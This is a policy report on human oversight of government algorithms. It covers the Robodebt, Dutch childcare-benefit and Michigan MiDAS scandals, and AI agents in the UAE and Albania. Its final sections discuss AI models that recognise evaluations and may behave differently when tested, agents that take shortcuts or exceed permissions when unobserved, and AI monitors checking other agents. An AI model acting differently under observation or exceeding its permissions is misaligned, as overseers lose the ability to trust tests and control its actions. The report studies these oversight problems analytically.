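Officials rarely face a formal penalty for disagreeing with software, but they may expect more blame for a mistake if they made it against the software's advice. A natural experiment in Kentucky suggests that this expectation affects decisions. Judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some bail cases but not others, and the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions did not change. Because the judges had learnt nothing new about the defendant, Albright suggests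 that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake by letting the judge share responsibility for it.

More public attention does not necessarily make officials better at correcting the systems they review. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed in either period. Voters can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Benefit reviewers are in a similar position if auditors look for wrongful payments and ignore wrongful refusals.

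### When a better algorithm makes review worse

Review can fail even if all four premises are true, because the reviewer and the agency may want different things. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a principal who designs an algorithm, sees its prediction, and then either decides the case or passes it to a reviewer with private information. In this model, the reviewer combines all the evidence perfectly, so there is no automation bias.

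In an invented example, half of an agency's cases need an investigation, and the agency wants one whenever the need is more likely than not. The reviewer finds investigations burdensome, so starts one only when at least 75% sure that it is needed. The reviewer's own reading of the file is right 80% of the time.

Without an algorithm, a reviewer who reads a worrying file is 80% sure that something is wrong, which is enough to investigate. After reading a reassuring file, the reviewer puts the chance at 20% and closes the case. The reviewer therefore decides correctly 80% of the time.

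Now the agency adds an algorithm that is right 60% of the time. A low score reduces the chance that the case needs investigating from 50% to 40%. If the file is worrying, the chance rises again, but only to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%.

This is just under 75%, so the reviewer closes every low-score case, whatever the file contains, and decides 60% of them correctly. In high-score cases, the reviewer still follows the file and is right 80% of the time. Low and high scores are equally common, so overall accuracy falls to 70%. Taking back the low-score cases would not help the agency, because with only the score, it would close them too.

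| Algorithm's accuracy | Reviewer makes the decision | Agency follows the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 80% | 50% (a guess) |
| 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |

In this example, any algorithm between roughly 57% and 80% accurate is worse than none. A very accurate one is worth having, but compulsory review loses part of the benefit because the reluctant reviewer rejects some correct high scores. Xu proves more generally that passing a case to the reviewer is worthwhile only if the agency would make the same decision given the reviewer's information.

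One remedy in the model, for a reviewer who is reluctant to investigate, is an algorithm whose high scores are as informative as possible but whose low scores are only mildly reassuring, so that a worrying file could still lead to an investigation. To design this, the agency would have to know how reluctant and how well informed the reviewer is, which few agencies do. It would also have to justify withholding information from its own officials. Xu shows that bringing the reviewer's preferences closer to the agency's never leaves the agency worse off, so making investigations less burdensome may be a simpler solution.

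### Does a review requirement legitimise bad tools?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they fail to help and also do harm. People mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The promise of review still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line official who had the final say.

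Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of review works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, adds that many bad outcomes come from systems that work as designed. A reviewer who sees one output at a time may find each refusal reasonable, even if the system's objectives lead a benefits department to refuse too many people.

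One objection to Green is that some reviewers add information. One bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and the hotline workers protected children whose scores were far too low. A reviewer may also be worth having even if they lower average accuracy. For instance, an official able to stop Colorado's unlawful refusals of Medicaid to cancer patients could have prevented more harm than many small mistakes would cause.

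This reply shows that review is not always useless, but it doesn't undermine Green's proposal. We know that some judges and hotline workers helped because researchers measured their work. Most agencies that rely on review have no such evidence, and a policy that only requires a human reviewer gives them no reason to collect it.

### When review is a real check

Officials are most likely to correct a system's errors when they can consult something other than its output, such as the original records or the person affected. If they see only a model's summary of a file, they cannot notice what it left out. They also need enough practice at deciding cases unaided to recognize a wrong answer.

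An agency can measure whether its reviewers meet this standard. It could mix closed cases with known answers into their work, attach deliberately wrong outputs to some of them, and count how many errors each reviewer corrects and how many correct outputs each one wrongly overrides. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits all reviewers, because their skill varies so much. An agency might therefore let its best reviewers override freely and require a second opinion for the others. This policy would be hard to defend if the agency judged skill using cases where it could see only some of the outcomes, so the test needs to include wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments.

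Accepting and rejecting an output should take officials about the same effort, and the agency should examine both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Otherwise a low override rate may mean only that officials have learnt that accepting is safer for them. A high rate doesn't prove that officials review well either, as the bail judges show.

Finally, someone with the power to change the system has to see the overrides. If ten caseworkers in different offices each correct the same error, each may think it is a one-off, while the system keeps making it in every case they do not see.

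## What failed schemes show about lost oversight

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each ran a scheme that for years wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of people. We compare what the software did in each case, who knew it was wrong, how long correction took, what forced the correction, and which kinds of control became stronger or weaker.

### How averaging produced false debts

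Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, sometimes a year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a new scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, to compare the tax office's figures with the income that recipients had declared. From 2016 it asked people to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

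Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming for the other 13. She has received nothing she should not have. But her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, and on that income her benefit would have been

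500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The system therefore treats A$450 as an overpayment in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, for a total debt of A$5,850. A 10% penalty raises the debt to A$6,435.

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount all year, or if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers had to state only the financial year. The method suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who examined averaging for the royal commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt.

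The department had sometimes used averaging before, but usually after an officer had checked the file and tried to get details from the recipient and the employer. According to the royal commission's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those that looked most suspicious. The new scheme aimed to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old pace. To do this cheaply, the department dropped the officer's search and made recipients prove that they did not owe the money.

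Many could not. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the checks went back about five years. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and some letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the planned reviews would have gone ahead without any response from the recipient.

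### Who knew that Robodebt was unlawful

The first warnings came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging conflicted or might conflict with the law. The legal magazine LSJ reports that there is no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But in February 2015, Human Services told two ministers in writing that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legal changes.

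By early March 2015, the draft Cabinet paper did not mention averaging. It said that the scheme needed no legislation and, falsely, that it would not change how the department assessed income. Cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

The errors became public fairly quickly, and by the end of 2016 critics were asking whether averaging was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in January 2017 but concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

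Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The royal commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging without considering the relevant law, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

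The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings. The tribunal heard first-level cases in private and did not publish its decisions, but an appeal to the next level would have made them public. By accepting each defeat, the department could deal with one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income.

In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice also found that averaging was not permitted, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the first warning. Its senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had told it that parts of the method were unlawful.

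### Who was responsible and what it cost

Investigators disagree about how much dishonesty was involved. In the overview published by the Tasmanian Times, the royal commission said it was "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the scheme no longer needed a change in the law. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which examined them and 33 other witnesses in private hearings.

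The National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings in March 2026 were more mixed. It found serious corrupt conduct by two officials: the one who misled the Ombudsman, and a Human Services manager who intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet paper. But it accepted that some officials sincerely saw no difference in principle between the new use of averaging and its earlier use as a last resort. Others who had first thought the law must change were persuaded otherwise within weeks. The commission also blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law.

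The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four people, including Morrison, who later became prime minister. His department had put forward 51 budget proposals, and the spending committee usually worked from summaries by the finance department. The commission thought a minister in this position would naturally rely on officials' assurance that no legislation was needed. It also accepted Morrison's evidence, supported by the officials it questioned, that he had never asked to avoid legislation.

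The two commissions were answering different questions. Maladministration can be serious without being corrupt, and the anti-corruption commission agreed that there had been plenty of maladministration. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings. The government has since said that it will table the sealed chapter of the royal commission's report (Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*).

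Officials expected Robodebt's income checks to save A$1.1 billion. Under the scheme, the government pursued about 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, and the royal commission linked it to at least three suicides. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, cancel A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt scheme* puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

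The scheme seemed to extend the state's reach because the department could open far more cases, but much of the money it collected was not owed. Parliament lost control because officials replaced its fortnightly test with an annual one without changing the law. Accountability also fell, because recipients had to disprove debts that nobody had properly established, and the rulings that might have helped them stayed private.

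### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents qualified. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

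The model only chose files for officials to check. The size of the resulting debt depended mainly on the law, which the tax administration interpreted to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs had to repay the entire benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Many accounts nevertheless blame the model for the whole scandal. In an opinion article, for example, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud.

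Suppose care costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers 80% of it, and a family can prove only €9,500 of the costs. Under a proportionate rule, the family would keep €7,600 and repay €400. The all-or-nothing rule makes it repay the full €8,000, twenty times as much.

Political pressure made this worse. In 2013, news that gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits led politicians to demand tougher action against fraud. A special team at the tax administration then investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of their customers before establishing which parents had done anything wrong. Officials chose this method, and it would have harmed families even without the risk model.

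The worst outcomes came from the combination of a discriminatory model and a disproportionate law. If the tax administration had picked files at random, it would have avoided the model's discrimination, but families with a missing receipt would still have owed thousands of euros. Under a proportionate law, most honest mistakes would have led to small debts, but the model would still have sent more foreign citizens for checks.

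Officials knew about the problem long before they corrected it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families in one group investigation and recommended compensation. That year, a lawyer inside the tax administration wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards these parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament saw the memo only in 2020. Meanwhile, parents and their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing for answers.

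In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, the tax administration, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law*, examined Dutch anti-fraud policy more widely and again found failures in all three branches of the state.

Politicians had wanted strict enforcement and the administration provided it, so the inquiries make it hard to describe the scandal as a loss of command, at least at first. Politicians later lost command in a different sense, because ministers and parliament did not get the information they needed to change course. Accountability had already failed the families, because the court that should have protected them applied the same harsh rule.

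### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two disagreed. If the claimant did not answer in time, or chose the wrong answer, the system could issue a finding of fraud without an official looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

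MiDAS had a flaw much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the system could spread them over every week of the quarter. Someone who lost a job in the sixth week and then claimed benefits would appear to have hidden earnings. Many people also missed the questionnaire because the agency sent it to an online account they no longer used.

The agency later reviewed the findings it had made up to August 2015.

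| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by officials | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings, or roughly 70%, were wrong. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings. Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud still owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

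The error rate was much lower when officials took part, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. Officials still approved thousands of false accusations. The agency assumed that a mismatch plus no reply meant fraud, and that assumption was equally unsound whether an official or the software applied it.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. In October the US Department of Labor told states they could not base a finding on an automated match alone. Michigan corrected itself faster than Australia or the Netherlands, perhaps because the federal government funds the administration of unemployment insurance and could threaten the state with consequences. Compensation took longer. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages, and the state agreed to a US$20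 million settlement.

There is less evidence on who inside the agency knew, and when. The state could accuse more people and seize their tax refunds, but its control did not really grow, because most of the fraud it recorded did not exist.

### Does digital administration hide failures?

All three governments were digitally advanced, and the errors lasted for years in each. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that these two facts are connected. The title refers to ministers in imperial China who gained power because emperors could not read everything. Under the Ming dynasty, for example, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. The emperor could reject the draft, but writing a new one took far more effort than approving it, so the drafters gradually acquired much of the power to govern.

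Niu's argument about software has four steps:

1. Leaders depend on some intermediary to choose which documents they see and to draft their decisions.
2. AI systems do more and more of this work, and their drafts are fluent enough to look reliable.
3. Checking a draft against the full record costs more than approving it, so leaders mostly approve.
4. A smooth digital procedure also absorbs complaints, so fewer failures become public and leaders get fewer reasons to intervene.

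The first three steps resemble Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The fourth is more original and implies that better administration may weaken fire-alarm oversight. A government with few public failures might be very good at avoiding them or at keeping them quiet, and Niu points out that the public record would look the same in either case.

Niu tested this with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable was a United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1. Niu matched each outcome with the previous year's conditions, which left 80 country-years. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general trend.

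The main estimate was −1.004, so a rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded an incident. The standard error was 0.498, and the result was significant only at the 10% level. With ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.1 to 0.1, which includes both a very large effect and no effect. A second type of model gave a result significant at the 5% level, but it could use only six of the countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never.

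The data are weaker than the number of country-years suggests. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so the eight years of earlier conditions probably contain only four separate scores for each country. The outcome also fits the theory poorly, because the database covers AI failures in general, including those of private companies. It isn't obvious why a better government website would reduce news reports of a car manufacturer's accidents.

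Counting incidents also hides their size. Robodebt pursued more than 400,000 people, but the database records it as one incident, the same as a chatbot's embarrassing error. It groups 39 press reports under that incident. One of them, The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017), reported that the tribunal had set aside the benefit agency's debt decisions in 960 of 2,699 appeals in a year.

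Another of Niu's results fits the theory less well. The index had almost no relationship with the number of incidents per million people (−0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu describes this as the rate once an incident has become visible, and concludes that digital administration affects only whether failures come to light. But the estimate uses all 80 country-years, so it seems to include those with no recorded incidents. If digital governments were hiding failures, we would expect the overall rate to fall too.

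Niu calls the statistical work a plausibility probe and accepts that it cannot show whether quieter governments are safer. The work is best read as a reason to collect better data, such as a comparison between the share of automated decisions that independent reviewers find wrong and the share that draw complaints.

### Did the machines escape, or did people ignore the warnings?

Niu also uses Robodebt as an example, and suggests that the automated system insulated Cabinet from the effects of its policy. The record only partly supports this. Much like the Ming emperors, Cabinet ministers trusted a short summary instead of reconstructing the evidence, and so approved a paper that left out income averaging. But officials wrote that paper before the software existed. Once the system was running, journalists, tribunal members and recipients all raised the alarm within two years.

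If governments had lost control of their machines, we would expect errors to surprise the people in charge, who would correct them soon after finding out. If leaders had instead used machines to get round objections, we would expect early warnings, slow correction and some effort to keep the objections quiet.

| Scheme | Early documented warning | Practice ended | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
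| Robodebt | Internal advice, late 2014 | November 2019 | A court challenge and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | All-or-nothing rule, October 2019 | Pressure from parents, press and parliament, then a court ruling |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Unclear; the system started in October 2013 | Fully automated findings, 2015 | A lawsuit, followed by federal instructions |

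The dates support the second explanation, at least for Australia and the Netherlands. People chose to average incomes, to treat silence as an admission and to use nationality as a sign of risk. People also decided not to appeal against tribunal rulings and to leave legal advice in draft. In all three schemes, the software pursued no aim that its designers had not given it.

The anti-corruption commission's findings suggest that warnings about Robodebt often stopped before reaching leaders, so it is too simple to say that leaders ignored them. The lawyers who saw the problem did not decide the policy, and some of those who decided it had received false assurances. The judge who approved the 2020 settlement called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but thought the evidence pointed to a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The case for deliberate avoidance is stronger for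 some officials in 2017 and 2018, who had by then seen the criticism and the rulings, than for ministers in 2015.

Software still made a large difference. With the same unlawful rule and its old staff, the department could have harmed perhaps 20,000 people a year, and an officer who telephoned an employer would have found many of the mistakes. Automation removed both the limit on numbers and the step at which someone might have noticed a mistake. The bad instruction therefore had far more effect than it would have had under manual processing, as any instruction would in a more obedient administration.

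Better monitoring of software would help if leaders did not know about its errors, but if they had already heard the objections, those objections need to be harder to set aside. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to budget proposals, bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention and publishing those rulings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had adopted the changes to budget proposals by February 2026.

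Habits may be harder to change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four Australian agencies respond when they lose at the tribunal, and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from the results. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services said, publicly this time, that it would review debts based on another disputed method of spreading income by following its own interpretation of the law, even though a recent tribunal decision had cast doubt on that interpretation.

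### What famous failures cannot tell us

These schemes and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system are famous because they did great harm and somebody eventually exposed them. Systems that work well, or whose errors an agency fixes in the first month, rarely get a public inquiry. Systems whose errors nobody has discovered are also missing from the record. We therefore cannot use these three cases to estimate how often automation goes wrong or how long correction usually takes.

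The failures may also share features that did not cause them. Robodebt and the Dutch scheme, for example, both continued despite internal legal objections. But suppose lawyers object to 30 of every 100 government systems, and agencies resolve the problem in 28 of them. The other two might both become scandals, and an inquiry into each would find an ignored warning, even though agencies had acted on most warnings. Researchers would have to study both groups to learn what separates the two from the 28.

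A single case can still disprove a general claim. Robodebt shows that public criticism, an ombudsman and hundreds of tribunal rulings can fail to stop an unlawful scheme within a few years. Michigan shows that the error rate can stay high after officials are put back into the process if they apply the same bad rule.

A government could find out how common such failures are by picking systems at random from a public register, such as Canada's, and having independent reviewers decide a sample of cases again from the original evidence. The sample should include people who never complained, since most of Robodebt's victims never reached the tribunal.

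## AI agents as delegates of government

Robodebt's software averaged people's incomes using a method officials had specified. An AI agent receives a goal and works out some of the steps itself, so it is closer to the kind of delegate that theories of bureaucracy describe. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have both announced that AI will take over large parts of their governments' work, but so far they have handed over much less.

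### The Emirati plan

In April 2026, the Emirati government said it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

The first four agents, launched in May, mostly help staff. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) lists tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. The customer service agent finds information for the employee who answers the citizen. The tax agent is supposed to check data faster. Checking data is probably easier to automate than choosing which firms to audit, because the records contain most of the information required.

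Much of the work since then has been preparation. *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that the first phase consisted of building skills, surveying government services and setting priorities. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. It also reviewed a plan to open an assistant called Mira to all users of federal services from March 2027.

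The wording of the target has changed too. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the aim as "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures. A case that an official decides after reading an agent's summary could count towards this target, but hardly towards April's version. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's technology chief quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thought 50% was achievable if it included AI-assisted services. He expected problems of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

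It also matters whether the government counts procedures or cases. Suppose a ministry runs 100 procedures, and ten of them account for 90% of its cases. If it converts 50 of the others, it meets a target based on procedures, but agents handle only about 6% of cases. If it converts the ten busiest instead, agents handle 90% of cases, but the ministry is still far below that target.

In the strategy, the government also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%. This may mean a 90% cut in errors, for example from ten in a hundred to one, because work that is already 90% correct cannot become 90% more accurate. WAM gives no starting error rate, which anyone outside the government would need to check the improvement under either reading.

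The plan gives the UAE's rulers a new way to direct their ministers. Dubai Media Office reports that ministers and directors general will be judged on how well and how fast they adopt the technology. Each minister heads the team responsible for the change, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have gone further, with targets of 75% and prizes for the best agents (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*). The ministry's prize is for agents with measurable impact, but ministers are judged partly on speed, so a minister who discovers that an agent is not ready has a reason not to report it. Australia's anti-corruption commission partly blamed Robodebt on a rushed timetable and pressure from above.

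Another Emirati system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, could increase command more directly. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse proposals, make recommendations to ministers and monitor how ministries carry out decisions (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*, 2026). The Cabinet might gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because it could check many more decisions than before. But if ministers read only the recommendations, some of that authority passes to whoever configures the assistants, much as the Ming emperors lost some of theirs to the secretaries who drafted their replies.

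### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps Albanians use e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it the title of minister and a role in public procurement, which has long been prone to corruption. Rama wanted AI to handle 95% of procurement, including evaluating bids, leaving only the final signature to an official, according to Lajmifundit's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale*.

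A year later, it was still unclear what Diella did in tenders. The head of the procurement agency told journalists that the project was still in development (El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, which the World Bank had approved, but the government had yet to build the system (Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*).

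Rama has since described a smaller role for AI. In November 2026 he announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that people would be able to check the whole procurement process by hand, rather than having it "closed off on Diella's screen" as in the original idea (Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* lists the tasks as analysing risk, preparing documents and keeping a file on each business, so that bidders don't have to collect the same papers every time. These tasks could save a lot of work, but they fall far short of choosing the winners. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes Rama as saying that the government does not delegate final decisions to Diella.

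The argument for Diella, Albania's AI minister, was that software cannot take bribes or favour relatives, but officials still build the software, run it and buy its components. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that developed and operates Diella, and accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). The agency's director general has been charged and is under house arrest. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing, and no court has yet tested the allegations. If they are true, moving discretion from the officials who evaluate bids to the agency that designs the system would not have given it to less corrupt officials.

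### Promises and measured results

Supporters of AI agents expect them to do much more than speed up paperwork. *The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper by Luukas Ilves (formerly Estonia's chief information officer), Manuel Kilian and colleagues, describes how agents could run a whole procedure towards a stated outcome instead of following fixed steps. Governments could offer services before people apply, and regulators could check compliance continuously instead of inspecting now and then. These changes mostly promise greater reach, as this report uses the term.

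The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was more cautious in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examined 200 government uses of AI. It also saw large potential benefits, but warned that skewed data can lead to harmful decisions, opaque systems weaken accountability and overreliance on AI can spread errors. It found that governments often struggle to get beyond pilot projects and to measure results.

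The disagreement is partly about timing. The white paper describes what agents could do in a government that had redesigned its procedures and connected its records, while the OECD looked at governments with old computer systems and too few skilled staff. This is Williams's distinction between what an organisation could do and what it does. But the OECD also warns that an agent that can act across connected registers can carry a mistake from one to the next, and this would apply to the redesigned government as well.

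The Emirati and Albanian announcements report no error rates and no comparison with officials doing the same work. The National reports a 92% satisfaction rate for priority digital services in the Emirates, but this figure is not specific to AI agents, and customers can be satisfied with a payment they should not have received.

The closest published result comes from the trial at Colorado's labour department, where staff did no better with questions suggested by a language model than without them. Staff could edit or delete the suggestions, so the trial is weak evidence about agents that act by themselves.

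### Choosing and instructing an agent

Legislatures and ministers control officials by selecting, instructing, monitoring, rewarding, punishing and ultimately dismissing them. These tools work very differently on an AI agent.

Selecting an AI agent looks much easier than selecting an official. A department can interview a job applicant for an hour, but it can test an AI agent on 10,000 old cases before giving it a live one. It can also compare several agents on the same cases and make as many copies of the best one as it needs, whereas it cannot copy an excellent caseworker.

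Governments can test what an AI agent does when it doesn't know the answer. A good caseworker would ask a colleague. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting it does not know. The table uses figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last two columns apply each rate to 1,000 hypothetical cases that the model cannot decide correctly.

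| Model | Guesses when it cannot answer correctly | Wrong decisions | Cases passed to an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 590 | 410 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 110 | 890 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 40 | 960 |

The firm's test covers factual questions, so the rates may be quite different for an agent that can consult the department's rules. The guessing rate also doesn't show how often the model cannot decide. An agent that cannot decide 10% of cases and guesses in 59% of those gets 5.9% of all cases wrong. Another that cannot decide 30% and guesses in 11% of those gets only 3.3% wrong, but passes almost 27% to officials. Which agent is better depends on how many officials the department has kept and how much harm a wrong decision does.

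Tests become less informative when a model suspects that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its Claude models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves as intended, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). However, a model may suspect a test without acting any differently.

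For routine government work, this problem affects some errors more than others. An agent that has misunderstood the rule on carers' earnings will probably misapply it in both tests and real cases. Tests are less reliable at showing whether an agent takes shortcuts or exceeds its permissions when nobody seems to be checking. Tests of people have the same weakness, and the Colorado staff seem to have worked more carefully during the trial. The usual remedy is to hide test cases among real ones. This is harder with an agent that can look up claimants in other registers, because an invented claimant will have no tax record.

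A minister's new instructions can reach every copy of an agent overnight, as a change to coded rules can. The department can also write them in ordinary language, without turning a word like "normally" into a formula. But if the guidance doesn't settle what the word means in a particular case, the agent's training determines how it interprets the word, and the supplier usually controls that training.

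### What complete logs can and cannot do

An official's file contains what the official chose to write down, whereas a department can make an AI agent record every document it opens, every register it searches and every message it sends. This greatly reduces what delegation theory calls hidden action, meaning conduct that the department cannot observe.

A reviewer can also rerun a case with one fact changed. If Dutch parents had suspected that an agent was treating foreign citizens more harshly, an auditor could have changed only the nationality on a thousand files and compared the results. Nobody can do this with an official who remembers the case. This test requires the department to keep the exact version of the model that made the decision and the documents the model used.

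The difficulty is the quantity. If an agent takes 20 steps in each of a million cases, its log has 20 million entries. Auditors will read a sample, and a sample can easily miss an error that affects a small group. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses every claimant in an unusual situation that applies to one case in a thousand. The chance that 500 randomly chosen cases include none of these claimants is

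0.999^500 ≈ 61%.

The auditors will therefore probably find nothing, although the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year. Human caseworkers might disagree about how to treat such claimants, which could lead somebody to ask what the rule means, but copies of the same agent will usually agree with each other.

Complete logs are very useful once somebody has found the error. The department can search for every case with the same feature, correct the instruction and pay all 1,000 people, including those who never complained. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, a single complaint (a "fire alarm") can start a thorough search for other cases (a "police patrol"). Under Robodebt, by contrast, the department settled individual appeals and left everyone else's debts in place. Even with complete logs, somebody would still have to order a general correction.

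Developers and agencies increasingly use a second AI system to monitor the first. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and often the reasoning text the agent produces while planning them. It can read all 20 million entries, but it is also a delegate, and somebody has to check its work for mistakes. If both systems come from the same supplier, they may overlook the same things.

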